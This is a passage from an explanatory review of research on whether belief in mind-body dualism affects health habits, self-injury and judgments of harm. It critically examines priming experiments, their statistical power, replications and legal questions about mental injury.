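In Study 3, Forstmann's team reversed the experiment. Twenty-nine people, 26 of them women, looked at eight pictures of either unhealthy things, such as ice cream and ready meals, or healthy things, such as fruit and vegetables. They then chose a pair of circles. Those who had seen the unhealthy pictures averaged 4.08 and the others 3.06 (*d* = 0.80, *p* = 0.042).

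Forstmann and colleagues reason that people sometimes cope with danger by detaching themselves from their bodies, as survivors of life-threatening events and childhood trauma have described. If unhealthy food also threatens the body, seeing it might cause a milder form of this detachment, and believing in dualism might be a way of coping with the threat.

Findings about ice cream may not extend to trauma, though, and the size of this result is strange. The people who saw unhealthy pictures were the only group in the paper whose average fell on the dualist side of the midpoint. They scored higher than the people in Study 1 who had just read a text explaining dualism. The samples were different and small, so chance may account for that. But if pictures of dessert do shift people's answers more than reading about dualism does, the circles may measure something more changeable than a view about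 the nature of the mind.

### What the comparison can show

None of the experiments included a neutral text, so the dualism text could have made people care less about their health or, equally, the physicalism text could have made them care more. Forstmann and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and suggest that teaching at-risk groups a more physicalist outlook could improve their health. If the physicalism text caused the difference, nobody has shown that prompting dualism makes people neglect their health.

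Another, simpler explanation is that a text about the physical basis of the mind is likely to make readers think about their bodies, which may make them more inclined to eat vegetables, whatever they believe about souls. Using a neutral text for comparison would not rule this out. Researchers would need a text that discusses the body just as much without taking a position on the mind.

The sizes of the effects point the same way. Suppose the text in Study 1 changed people's answers about health only by changing their belief in dualism. In a simple linear model, the effect on health should then equal the effect on belief multiplied by the correlation between belief and health within each group:

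*effect on health = effect on belief × correlation between belief and health*

The text moved belief by 0.57 standard deviations and reported health habits by 0.51, so the correlation between the two would have to be about 0.9 for the change in belief to explain the change in habits. Even the two sets of ratings of the same lunches in Study 5 correlated at only 0.44. A choice between circles seems unlikely to correlate twice as strongly with people's health habits.

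Two things weaken this argument. One pair of circles is a crude measure of belief, so the text may have changed belief more than the measure recorded. Both effects are also uncertain, with only 66 participants. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on health runs from roughly zero to 1, so the true effect could be much smaller than 0.51, which would make the required correlation more believable. Still, either the effect on health was smaller than it looked, or the text probably worked partly through something other than belief.

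Only Study 1 checked whether the text had changed participants' beliefs. Studies 2, 4 and 5 included no such check, even though Studies 2 and 5 used different priming tasks. None of the five studies tested the two mechanisms that might link dualism to neglect: seeing the body as a mere shell and feeling that the mind is beyond physical harm. Forstmann and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people come to see their bodies as tools.

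### How likely were five successes?

When every study in a set gives a significant result, the strength of the evidence depends partly on the *power* of each study, the probability that it will give a significant result if the effect is real and of a certain size. Small studies of moderate effects have low power, so some of them should give non-significant results even when the effect exists.

The calculation below is original to this report, not taken from the 2012 paper, and has not been peer reviewed. It assumes that the true effect in each study equalled the observed effect, and estimates how often a study of the same size would then reach *p* < 0.05.

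| Study | Outcome | *p* | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reported health habits | 0.047 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Attitudes to healthy activities | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Belief in dualism after seeing pictures | 0.042 | 0.54 |
| 4 | Choice of cookbook | 0.049 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Students' ratings of their own lunch | 0.022 | 0.64 |

Most of the values are close to one half for a simple reason. If the true effect lies right on the threshold, chance will push the result above it about half the time and below it the other half. Since different people took part in each study, multiplying the five values gives the probability that all of them would succeed:

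*0.51 × 0.50 × 0.54 × 0.50 × 0.64 ≈ 0.044*

How suspicious the five results look together depends on how one treats Study 2, which had a sample of 30 men and a p-value of 0.053. Forstmann and colleagues effectively loosened the threshold just enough to count it as a success, and on that basis the probability of five successes is about 5 per cent. If the threshold stays at 0.05, there are four successes out of five, and the chance of doing at least that well is about 24 per cent, which is unremarkable.

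Other choices matter less. Using the coder's ratings in Study 5 instead of the students' own gives a little under 4 per cent. Leaving out Study 3, because it tested the reverse effect, gives about 8 per cent.

The assumption about the true effects matters much more, because small studies estimate effects badly. If the true effects were half as large as the observed ones, the chance of five successes would be about 2 in 10,000. If the true effects were large enough to give each study 80 per cent power, the chance would be about one in three. But at that power, roughly three in five studies should produce a *p*-value below 0.01, and none of these five did.

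Etz (2014), in *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?*, traces the method to a test that John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos published in 2007. In *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science* (2014), the psychologist Gregory Francis applied a version of it to the journal that published the dualism experiments, and reported problems in 36 of 44 articles from 2009 to 2012. A low figure for the dualism paper would therefore be typical of its journal and period.

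Francis, Tanzman and Matthews (2014), in *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science*, write that too many successes might indicate that researchers left out failed studies, that the experiments or analyses were flawed, or that the theory does not fit the data. Leaving out failures need not be dishonest, since a team might blame an unsuccessful study on a badly written questionnaire and not think it worth reporting.

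Etz questions the value of the test, complaining that Francis applies it to journals that everyone already knows favour positive results. Van Boxtel and Koch (2016), in *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, question its reliability. They argue that the outcome depends on which experiments and significance tests the analyst includes, and that Francis wrongly flagged one of their papers by including inappropriate ones. The dispute over Study 2 is an example of the problem they describe.

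The calculation also does not show that dualism has no effect. If the texts and pictures did nothing, and the researchers ran only these five studies and analysed each in one planned way, the chance of five significant results in the predicted direction would be about 1 in 100 million. The calculated chance of five to ten per cent is low, but far higher than that. The figures could easily be explained by luck, or by a real effect that is smaller than the published one, combined with some unreported failures or flexible analysis.

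### An attempt to repeat it

The psychologist Michael Philipp and his colleagues tested the idea on a new group of people in an experiment described in *Dualistic beliefs effects on health behaviours* (Philipp, 2017). They primed young adults with dualism or physicalism and then measured several indicators of health. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

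The results suggested that dualism might weaken people's sense of control over their own health. But the strong effect on health-related behaviour that the 2012 team had reported was "less clear". Philipp also surveyed 100 New Zealand residents and found that dualists rated their health as poorer. This is consistent with a link between dualism and health, but it doesn't show whether one causes the other.

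This evidence is hard to weigh. Philipp presented the work at a conference in 2016 and posted the slides the following year, so it counts as a talk rather than a peer-reviewed paper. His abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect. "Less clear" could mean a smaller effect, an effect on only some indicators, or no effect.

An experiment would need about 125 people, nearly twice as many as took part in Study 1, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect the size of the one found there. If the true effect were half that size, it would need nearly 500. We would learn very little from an unclear result in a small experiment, but the same result in a large one would count heavily against the 2012 finding.

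Philipp's experiment was also a conceptual replication: it tested the same idea with a different procedure. If such a study fails, defenders of the original can blame the changes. A failed direct replication, with the same texts and measures, would be harder to explain away. A web search found no direct replication by an independent team, although an unpublished one may exist. In *Mind-Body Dualism and Health Revisited*, Burgmer and Forstmann (2018) replicated the correlation between dualism and health behaviour with 1,710 participants, but they are two of the three original researchers.

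### Can a prime change behaviour?

The dualism experiments appeared just as psychologists were losing confidence in priming. In the field's most famous study, which John Bargh and his colleagues published in 1996, students unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age and then walked more slowly down a corridor. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming*, a critical blog post from 2026, puts the effects at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations in two experiments with 30 students each. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and his colleagues used a larger sample and automatic timing and failed to reproduce the result. In a second experiment, they found that primed participants walked more slowly only when the experimenters expected them to.

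That is one reason it would be useful to know what the cafeteria experimenters knew. Expectations are less likely to explain the results of Studies 1 to 4, at least where participants did everything online.

Replication Index also combined 15 tests of the old-age effect and corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. The estimate was 0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. Even if that estimate is right, an experiment with 30 students would reach significance only about a fifth of the time, so Bargh had about a 4 per cent chance of two successes in a row. This calculation has the same limits as the one above.

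The best evidence for priming comes from *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that pooled 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 on people's behaviour. The effect was smaller in unpublished work, at 0.26. One correction for selective publication still left an effect of 0.14, even on the extreme assumption that a supportive result was 10,000 times as likely to be published as an unsupportive one. Abstract primes such as God or money worked about as well as primes that named a behaviour, which gives some reason to think that priming a belief about the mind could work too.

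Other figures in the same analysis are less favourable. The preregistered results averaged 0.02, or practically nothing. Another correction assumes that results were severely selected. The corrected average is 0.27 if researchers tend to put aside studies with no significant effect in either direction, and 0.03 if they tend to put aside everything except significant effects in the direction they predicted. Dai and colleagues prefer the higher figure because their data include negative effects as well as positive ones, though researchers who set out to confirm a prediction have an obvious reason to favour results in the direction they predicted.

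Dai and colleagues also warn against relying on the preregistered results. There were only 13, and the interval around their average runs from −0.20 to 0.24, so a small effect is still possible. Most came from replications, and researchers who run replications also make choices about procedure and may find a failure easier to publish than a success. These cautions are reasonable, but preregistration is meant to prevent the kind of selection in dispute, so the near-zero average deserves more weight than 13 results would normally get.

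The average of 0.37 does not apply directly to the dualism experiments. Dai and colleagues excluded studies that compared a prime with its opposite and studies whose outcomes were self-reports. The dualism experiments would probably not qualify, since each of the four that primed a belief compared dualism with physicalism. This design could make an effect easier to detect, because two texts arguing for opposite views should produce a bigger difference than one such text and a neutral one. The texts were also far more explicit than a handful of words hidden in a puzzle. Participants in the cafeteria had to explain the idea and apply it to their own lives, which is closer to a short lesson than to the priming that critics usually have in mind.

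### The parallel with free will

Experiments that challenge belief in free will offer a closer comparison. In 2008, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people who read arguments against free will were more likely to cheat. Forstmann and colleagues cite that work as an example of how beliefs about metaphysics, the basic nature of reality, can affect behaviour. In both sets of experiments, participants read a short text for or against a philosophical claim and then do something that seems unrelated.

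Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the result in five studies, four of them preregistered, reported in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* Their samples ranged from 162 to 982 people, compared with 30 and 122 in the original studies. Some participants read an excerpt by the biologist Francis Crick, while others spent up to a minute on each of 15 statements, such as the claim that science has shown free will to be an illusion.

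The researchers measured cheating in three of the studies. Participants worked through 15 test questions on paper, saw the correct answers, and reported their own scores, knowing that the top scorers could win a $10 bonus. The researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied, but if arguments against free will encouraged cheating, the people who read them should have reported higher scores on average.

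In all three studies, the experimental group's average was slightly lower than the control group's, although chance could explain the differences. In the largest study, the experimental group claimed an average of 9.88 correct answers and the control group claimed 10.11. Vohs and Schooler had found differences of more than 0.8 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

In the first three studies, the texts had no detectable effect on the main measure of belief in free will. In the two largest studies, belief fell by 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations, whereas Vohs and Schooler had reported drops of 1.20 and 1.46. Belief fell more, by 0.43 and 0.29, when participants simply used a slider to rate how much they agreed that they had free will. The texts evidently could change people's beliefs a little, but they did not increase cheating.

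Across the three studies that used them, the statements also increased belief in scientific determinism, the idea that things such as genes fix a person's future, more than they reduced belief in free will, the belief they were meant to change. Nadelhoffer and colleagues estimate that researchers would need over 1,500 people per group for a good chance of detecting the change in belief on the main scale, let alone any change in behaviour. Study 1 of the dualism paper had 66 people in total and reported a shift in belief of 0.57.

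None of this refutes the dualism experiments. Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran their studies online, and although they screened out people who failed attention checks, participants at home may take a text less seriously than students in a lab. A short text might also change people's views about dualism more easily than their belief in free will, because people have years of practice at thinking of themselves as free, while many have probably never considered whether the mind is separate from the body. It also takes much less to get someone to choose chips over salad than to lie for money.

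Belief in dualism and belief in free will may not be closely connected. Forstmann's team mentions preliminary data in which the two were largely unrelated. Forstmann and Burgmer (2018) later argued that studies of this link disagree because belief in dualism has several dimensions, which researchers, including themselves in 2012, had treated as one. If they are right, a text could change one dimension without changing the one that matters for health.

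A better replication of the 2012 experiments would therefore answer a fairly narrow question. If several hundred people read the same texts and then ate the same lunches whichever text they had read, that would show that reading about an idea for a few minutes does not change what people eat. It would reveal little about people who have believed since childhood that the body is a temporary home for the soul, and who have had decades to decide how well to look after it.

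## Do people who believe in separation treat their own bodies worse?

In some surveys, people who see mind and body as further apart report slightly worse health habits, but in others they don't. Nobody has established whether the belief affects the habits or the reverse. In a 2026 study of people who deliberately injure themselves, however, those with the most severe history tended to see mind and body as closer together.

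Most of this research measures beliefs that people already hold, so it can include lifelong believers in souls.

### Circles, habits and a shopping street

In the first of six studies in Burgmer and Forstmann's 2018 paper, 304 adults on Mechanical Turk chose a pair of circles to show how separate they thought mind and body were, and rated how well 26 statements about healthy habits described them. People who chose circles further apart reported less healthy habits. The correlation was −0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.32 to −0.08), so dualism accounted statistically for about 4 per cent of the variation in reported habits. People whose circles were one standard deviation (1.4 steps) further apart rated their habits 0.16 points lower, on average, on a seven-point scale.

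The second study relied on what people were doing rather than how they described themselves. Over three days, research assistants who didn't know the hypothesis approached passers-by at six places in the centre of a large German city, three associated with healthy behaviour and three with unhealthy behaviour. The 313 participants chose their circles before answering any questions about health.

| Places compared | Average at the less healthy place | Average at the healthier place | *d* | *p* |
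|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food restaurant and salad bar | 4.06 | 2.86 | 0.78 | below 0.001 |
| Conventional and organic supermarket | 3.26 | 2.96 | 0.23 | 0.245 |
| Escalator and stairs | 3.51 | 3.00 | 0.34 | 0.084 |

With all the locations combined, people at the less healthy places averaged 3.60 on the circles and people at the healthier places averaged 2.94 (*d* = 0.45, *p* < 0.001). Most of that difference came from the restaurants. Chance could explain the supermarket result or the stairs result on its own, but both differences were in the predicted direction, and pooling them gives a *p* of about 0.04, which is some evidence of a link outside the restaurants too.

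People chose where to eat and shop, so the groups may have differed in many ways. Burgmer and Forstmann found that the result held when they took education into account, and that people at the healthier restaurants and shops had not spent more money. But something they did not measure might still explain the result. An interest in yoga, for example, might lead someone both to a salad bar and to the view that mind and body are one. However, that interest would probably also lead people to the organic supermarket, where the difference was smallest.

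St Quinton and Crescioni (2024), in *Free to be Healthy?*, used a different questionnaire and found no link between dualism and health behaviour. They measured dualism with five statements, such as "The human mind cannot simply be reduced to the brain", and asked one question about each of six behaviours: eating fruit and vegetables, exercising, keeping to a low-fat diet, drinking, snacking and smoking. Dualism did not correlate with any of them in a sample of 297 young adults, or in a second sample of 249 people who reported their behaviour four weeks after their beliefs.

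Each of these null results is weaker evidence on its own than it looks, because an average of 26 answers is a much steadier measure than one answer. By a rough estimate, a correlation of 0.20 with such an average would shrink to about 0.09 with a typical single question, and a sample of 300 would detect that only about a third of the time. But St Quinton and Crescioni ran twelve tests and found no link, which is harder to explain by noisy measures, even though the tests overlap. Their scale may also have missed the relevant belief, since many physicalists would agree that the mind can't simply be reduced to the brain.

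Burgmer and Forstmann had suggested that belief in free will could hide such a link. Dualists are more likely to believe in free will, and people who believe in it may feel more able to control their health, which could offset any harm dualism does. Belief in free will went with healthier behaviour in both of St Quinton and Crescioni's samples. Its correlation with exercise was about 0.6, which is remarkably high for a single question. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare dualists and physicalists who believe in free will equally strongly.

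### Why would a dualist exercise less?

The 2012 paper offered two possible reasons. A dualist might value her body only as a shell, or she might feel that her mind is safe whatever happens to her body. The 2018 studies tested a mild version of the second reason. Burgmer and Forstmann assumed that people want to feel well and identify more with their minds than with their bodies. On that assumption, someone who cares little about her body for its own sake still has a reason to go for a run if she thinks her mood depends on her physical condition, but not if she thinks her mind is largely independent of her body.

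They measured this belief, which I will call *dependence*, with seven statements such as "How I feel is largely dependent on my physical well-being". In research on dualism and health, this is the closest measure of whether people believe a mind can be hurt through its body. But it measures a different belief, since "how I feel" suggests mood more than injury. Someone could think that a cold lowers her mood but that no blow could destroy her mind.

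Among 299 people, those who placed the circles further apart scored lower on dependence, with a correlation of −0.54. That is strong for psychology, but it may be because the two measures partly capture the same belief. Forstmann and Burgmer acknowledge in *The nature of mind scale (NOMS)* that people can read overlapping circles in several ways. A participant who takes the overlap to mean mutual influence has already indicated that her body affects her mind, and she does so again when she responds to the seven statements. Her answers on the two measures would then agree whatever she thought minds were made of.

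People can also believe that the mind is immaterial but still affected by the body, and those who do have as much reason as physicalists to exercise. When Forstmann and Burgmer asked 1,074 people about eight philosophical positions, one of the most popular was interactionism, Descartes's view that the mind and body are distinct but act on each other. In the interview study *Exercising body but not mind*, most participants divided health into mental and physical parts but thought that each affects the other. One recalled that being overweight had been uncomfortable mentally as well as physically.

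Burgmer and Forstmann therefore ran an experiment in which they gave 201 people a short statement of physicalism and randomly assigned them to list two examples that supported it or two that refuted it. They chose this design so that everyone could start from a familiar view, since most people lean towards physicalism when asked outright. Participants who argued for physicalism then averaged 5.18 out of 7 on dependence, and those who argued against it averaged 4.76 (*d* = 0.41, *p* = 0.004).

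Random assignment makes this better evidence than the correlation, but the task may have changed dependence without changing anyone's dualism. The statement didn't mention health, though participants' own examples could. Someone looking for a case against physicalism might remember a friend who stayed cheerful through chemotherapy, then score lower on dependence because she had just thought of a person whose mood didn't decline with his health. Burgmer and Forstmann report no measure of dualism after the task that could show whether participants' views of the mind had also changed.

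Two further studies tested the link from dependence to health. Among 297 people, those who scored higher on dependence also attached more importance to 22 healthy behaviours, with a correlation of 0.36. The last study, an experiment, ran in the two days before New Year's Day 2017. Its 296 participants read either that mental well-being often depends on physical condition or that physical condition can leave it largely unaffected. They then gave three examples from their own lives to support what they had read, and expanded on the best one.

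People who had argued for dependence then believed in it much more strongly than the others did, scoring 5.29 compared with 4.07. Participants also rated their commitment to eight resolutions, such as trying to spend more time outdoors. Those who had argued for dependence averaged 4.96 and the others 4.67, a difference that was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.22, *p* = 0.067). Burgmer and Forstmann acknowledge this when they report the result, but in their general discussion they write that the belief "affected health-related outcomes".

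Resolutions are an awkward measure of health because people may not resolve to do what they already do. A postman who walks for five hours a day, for example, has little reason to resolve to spend more time outdoors.

On average, participants in all of these studies accepted that the body affects how they feel. Even those who had just argued that it often doesn't scored 4.07, almost exactly neutral. The studies therefore compared people who accept this dependence firmly with people who accept it less firmly. None of the groups, on average, thought their minds were unaffected by their bodies.

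### How much could this mechanism explain?

None of the six studies measured dualism, dependence and health in the same people. Combining the results of the two experiments still gives an estimate of the whole chain, from dualism through dependence to health. The calculation is this report's own.

Arguing for or against physicalism changed dependence by 0.42 points. In the New Year experiment, a 1.22-point difference in dependence went with a 0.29-point difference in resolutions. If smaller changes in dependence have proportionally smaller effects, then:

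*implied effect on resolutions = 0.42 × (0.29 ÷ 1.22) ≈ 0.10 points*

The standard deviation of the resolutions score was about 1.3, so this is a *d* of about 0.08. The 2012 experiments reported effects of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. An experiment would need about 5,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Allowing for sampling error in both experiments, the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.2.

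The calculation assumes that dualism affects health only through dependence. If dualists also neglect their bodies because they see them as shells, the total effect would be larger. The calculation also assumes that the New Year texts changed people's resolutions only by changing dependence. A participant who had just described how good she feels after a swim might resolve to exercise because she remembered that feeling, and then 0.08 would be too high. The calculation also treats two groups of online workers as interchangeable, and resolutions as a fair stand-in for what people eat or how often they exercise.

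A more persuasive text about dualism would presumably have an effect larger than 0.08. But to produce an effect of 0.5 by this route, it would have to change dependence by about 2.8 points on a seven-point scale. The New Year texts, which argued directly about dependence, changed it by less than half that much. So if the effects reported in 2012 were real and as large as they looked, they probably came mostly by another route.

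The correlations are much more consistent with one another than the experiments are. Multiplying the correlation between dualism and dependence by the correlation between dependence and health attitudes gives −0.54 × 0.36, or about −0.20, the figure Burgmer and Forstmann found for dualism and health habits in their first study. The two figures would match if dependence explained the whole link. They could also match if the dependence statements mainly identified people who pay attention to their bodies, and such people both choose close circles and eat well.

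Even if dualism has little direct effect on health, it might change how people respond to advice. Burgmer and Forstmann suggest that emphasising the physical basis of the self could help patients keep to their treatment. The conference abstract *Using trending norm messages to affect on-campus movement intentions* describes a related experiment, which randomly assigned 182 people to read either a message about what other people were increasingly doing or a control message. Among participants who believed more strongly that mind and body are connected, those who read the message about other people were more willing to sit less on campus. Beliefs about mind and body did not significantly change how the message affected plans to exercise more.

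### Could neglect come first?

Burgmer and Forstmann point out that their correlations could also arise because unhealthy behaviour leads people to believe in separation. People feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs (cognitive dissonance), and they often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. A man who has just eaten a cheeseburger can't undo it, but he can tell himself that it harms only his body, not his mind, which would lead him to place the circles further apart.

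The street study fits that explanation fairly well. The difference was largest at the restaurants, where people had already eaten, and smallest at the supermarkets, where they had only bought food. But the two restaurants also differed more in how healthy customers thought their food was. Customers rated their meals 2.84 out of 7 for healthiness at the fast-food restaurant and 5.57 at the salad bar, while shoppers at the two supermarkets rated their groceries 4.76 and 5.72. We would therefore expect the same pattern if dualism leads people to choose unhealthy food.

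Researchers could test the two explanations fairly cheaply by questioning some customers in the queue at a fast-food restaurant and others on the way out. The two groups should place the circles about equally far apart if dualism makes people more likely to eat burgers, but those on the way out should place them further apart if eating burgers makes people more dualist.

The existing experiments used pictures of food. Shin (2024), in *Mind-Body Dualism*, tested 77 South Korean students with a version of the picture experiment from 2012. Students who saw foods such as steak and ice cream averaged 3.94 on the circles, while those who saw foods such as salad and fruit averaged 3.15 (*d* = 0.51, *p* = 0.031). Shin also asked the students to rate how good the food was for health and animals, apparently before they chose their circles, which may have hinted at the purpose of the study. The bigger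 problem is that students who only look at pictures have no behaviour of their own to excuse, so if pictures alone change the circles they choose, dissonance about one's own behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

Shin also tested whether dualism affects health, using Korean translations of the 2012 texts with 69 students and then with another 58. This comes close to a direct replication by an independent researcher, although Shin asked only four health questions instead of the original 26. In both samples, students who had read the dualism text were less inclined to exercise regularly (*d* = 0.49 and 0.74). They did not differ significantly from the others in avoiding fat, having check-ups or washing their hands.

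Shin acknowledges that the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. With seven questions in each study, including three about animals and the environment, the usual correction would lower the threshold for significance to about 0.007. Neither exercise result (*p* = 0.045 and 0.008) meets that threshold. The paper also seems to contain a copying error, because the first study has identical averages for exercising and for buying fewer clothes but different test results. Still, exercise stood out in both samples, which makes it the best candidate for a larger replication.

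Poor health might also lead people to believe that mind and body are separate. Philipp found that dualists in New Zealand rated their health as worse, but these ratings don't show whether they neglected their bodies. Someone with chronic back pain may look after herself carefully and still come to think of her body as separate from herself.

Another factor could produce both the belief and the habits. Burgmer and Forstmann controlled for education in every study, and their results held. They also considered belief in an afterlife, since people who expect their souls to survive may see less need to preserve their bodies. They argue that this belief is not needed to explain their results, because they kept words such as "soul" out of their materials and because other researchers have found that dualism and afterlife belief are unrelated, or negatively related, when nothing has reminded people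 of death. But avoiding religious words does not remove participants' religious beliefs, so ruling out religion would require measuring it.

### Self-injury

If people harm their bodies because they see them as mere shells, those who injure themselves on purpose should be more dualist than others. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate damage to one's own body without the intention to die. About one in five adolescents worldwide has done it, and it increases the risk of later suicide.

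Iris Berent, Chelsea Boccagno and Jill Hooley reported the first study of the connection between self-injury and dualism in *Non-suicidal self-injury is linked to mind-body intuitions*, published in October 2026. They recruited 47 adults in the United States who had injured themselves repeatedly and 52 who never had. They call the study exploratory and did not preregister their analysis.

The participants completed Berent's replica and afterlife tasks, but the researchers changed the scoring. Berent's earlier score depended on how people distinguished thoughts from emotions and actions. Under the new score, participants counted as more physicalist the more often they said traits would appear in a copied body, compared with how often they said the same traits would survive death. This is an improvement because someone who expects the whole mind to survive death, and none of it to appear in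 the copy, now counts as a dualist.

Berent and her colleagues split the people with a history of self-injury into 23 with more episodes and 24 with fewer. Their estimates imply that, among people with no history, the odds of saying that a trait would appear in the replica were about 2.6 times the odds of saying that it would persist after death. The figure was about 3.7 for the group with more episodes, so they leaned further towards physicalism than people with no history (*p* = 0.012). It was about 1.6 for the group with fewer episodes, so they leaned more towards dualism than people with no history (*p* < 0.001).

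The researchers had predicted the result for the more severe group but not the one for the less severe group, which, if anything, differed more from people with no history of self-injury. Together, the two groups with a history average about 2.4, almost the same as people without one, so the study gives little reason to think that people who injure themselves are more physicalist in general. It does give evidence of a difference between more and less severe cases. When the researchers used the number of episodes instead of splitting the group, greater severity still went with greater physicalism (*p* = 0.02), but a single upward trend would not show that the less severe group was less physicalist than people with no history.

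Berent and her colleagues suggest that the unexpected result may reflect gender. Women made up 79 per cent of the less severe group and 69 per cent of those with no history, and Berent had previously found that women are more dualist than men. But a difference of ten percentage points is too small to account for the gap, because women and men would have to differ about five times as much as the replica and afterlife tasks differed from each other in the whole sample.

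The researchers also repeated the analysis with women only and report that the unexpected result disappeared. The estimate was −0.56, compared with −0.49 in the full sample, but it was no longer statistically significant because its standard error was five times as large. The estimate for the more severe group also changed sign, which the paper doesn't explain. The researchers may have coded the groups differently in this analysis, in which case the two sets of estimates are not comparable.

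Another possible explanation is that people in the two groups injure themselves for different reasons, and that difficulty in understanding emotions matters more in severe cases. The researchers proposed this only after seeing the data.

### Telling one kind of pain from another

Berent and her colleagues wanted to explain why some people say that physical pain relieves emotional distress, when one would expect it to make the distress worse. Their explanation starts from the ambiguity of bodily signals. People sometimes mistake hunger for anger, and physical and emotional pain seem to involve some of the same brain circuitry. A sense that mind and body are distinct could help people interpret such signals by prompting them to ask whether a feeling comes from their lives or their bodies.

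Someone with a weaker sense of that distinction may find her emotions harder to recognise. She might know that a conversation with a friend went terribly but seem to feel nothing, and be distressed by the mismatch. On this account, physical pain gives her a feeling she can identify, which eases her confusion. The researchers call the proposal "strictly speculative".

The researchers used a standard questionnaire to measure how strongly participants endorsed common reasons for self-injury. They did not measure how well participants recognised emotions, but reasoned that people who struggle to understand their feelings might accept fewer of these reasons. In the more severe group, the more physicalist participants tended to endorse fewer reasons. After the researchers corrected for two tests and adjusted for autistic traits and skill at reading other minds, only the result for reasons involving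 other people remained significant. That result depended on leaving out one participant who seemed inattentive, and the analysis included only 22 people.

Participants could also have rejected the questionnaire's reasons because they disliked the wording. The researchers had no information about depression or anxiety, which often accompany self-injury and could explain its association with weaker dualism.

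### Do the findings conflict?

The self-injury study and the health surveys may not be about the same belief. The health researchers mostly used the circles, while Berent and her colleagues asked about copied bodies and the afterlife. In Hoogeveen's survey of 24 countries, people's responses to the circles were unrelated to what they said about a dead grandmother's mind. Burgmer and Forstmann also found in their street study that answers to four other questions about dualism were unrelated to responses to the circles, though they attribute this to poor questions. Adding a measure of tacit belief may not help, since Berent and Sansiveri found that people who reject dualism when asked still associate minds with air.

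The behaviours also differ in purpose. Skipping the gym saves effort and usually isn't meant to change one's state of mind, whereas many people who injure themselves say they do it to change how they feel. Belief that the mind depends on the body could contribute to both findings. It gives most people a reason to look after their bodies, but it might lead a person in severe distress towards self-injury.

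Berent and her colleagues give a different explanation, which makes a different prediction. If the dependence explanation is right, people with a severe history of self-injury should agree strongly that their mental state depends on their bodies. If Berent's team is right, they should have trouble telling emotional signals from physical ones, such as anger from hunger, whatever they say about dependence. Nobody has yet given the seven dependence statements to people who injure themselves.

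The result for the more severe group conflicts with the shell idea, though the less severe group leaned the way the idea predicts. Both groups were too small for either result to be strong evidence for or against it.

Behaviour could also shape belief in both cases, but in opposite directions. The man with the cheeseburger has a motive to think that what he did to his body won't affect his mind. Berent and her colleagues point out that a person who injures herself and then feels less anguish has had an experience that seems to show that mind and body are connected.

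## Does belief in separation change how people judge harm to others?

Most of the evidence that dualism affects how people judge harm to others is indirect. Lay people disagree about whether a mental injury is a bodily one, and they blame an offender less after reading that his disorder lies in the brain, but both results could occur without dualism. In a set of studies that did measure dualism, people who scored higher on it tended to say they would help others slightly more.

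It is also unclear what dualism should predict. Forstmann and his co-authors expected dualists to treat the body as a shell, which implies that dualists should worry less about a stranger's broken leg than about her despair. Some legal scholars instead blame dualism for the law's tendency to take the broken leg more seriously. Dualism alone can't explain both. It gives people a reason to put the two injuries in different categories, but which one they consider worse depends on their other beliefs, such as how much control they think people have over their feelings.

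### Is a mental injury a bodily injury?

Courts often have to decide whether a mental injury counts as a bodily one. *Emotional Harm as “Bodily Injury” in the Law* (Shen, 2015) describes an airline passenger who developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) after a crash. The Supreme Court of New South Wales ruled that the passenger could recover damages under the Montreal Convention, an international agreement that covers "bodily injury". Many earlier courts had ruled that PTSD did not qualify unless the passenger had some other bodily injury. Car insurance policies use the same phrase and lead to similar disputes.

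*Dualism and doctrine*, an article on American law, traces several fundamental rules to dualism, the assumption that the operations of the mind are distinct from those of the body. For instance, someone who has been wronged cannot recover damages for mental harm alone, because the law rests on a presumption that he can "unfeel" suffering that arises in his mind, although nobody presumes that he can heal a fracture at will.

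Legal rules are poor evidence of what ordinary people believe, since lawyers made them, often for practical reasons. The legal scholar Francis Shen therefore studied lay people eligible for jury service. In *Mind, Body, and the Criminal Law*, he notes that people can be criminally liable for causing a bodily injury but not a purely mental one, although the criminal law says almost nothing about what "bodily injury" means. He reviewed the definitions in assault statutes and ran a series of empirical analyses. Lay people were confused about the term and disagreed about which injuries it covers, and their answers changed significantly with the definition in the jury instructions. He also concluded that neuroscientific evidence would probably lead jurors to count as bodily some injuries that people have traditionally seen as non-physical, unless an instruction limited its use.

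The disagreement suggests that lay people don't share a settled dualist or physicalist view that decides the matter. They should have agreed that PTSD is a bodily injury if they all thought of the mind as part of the body, or that it isn't if they all sharply separated the two. The effect of the instructions suggests that many people were trying to work out what a legal term means, which is reasonable for a juror.

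Even a firm answer would be weak evidence of whether a person believes in dualism. If a virus corrupts the software on a laptop, the owner can say that the machine is undamaged without thinking that software is immaterial, because by "the machine" she means the case, the screen and the circuits. A physicalist can likewise use "bodily" to mean flesh and bone, and deny that PTSD is a bodily injury while believing that it consists entirely of changes in the brain.

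The effect of neuroscientific evidence is a better sign of tacit dualism, because a consistent physicalist should not need a scan to know that PTSD or depression is physical. But jurors also have to decide whether a victim is telling the truth, and they may treat a scan as proof that the injury is real or severe. A scan could therefore persuade a juror who doubts the victim's honesty, whatever the juror believes about minds.

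Shen's question was also about classification, not severity. A juror could decide that PTSD is not a bodily injury and still think it much worse than a broken wrist. Persad (2016), in *Law, Science, and the Injured Mind*, writes that "we frequently discount mental, emotional, and psychological injury", but he is a legal scholar describing how people treat liability, and the remark doesn't come from a survey.

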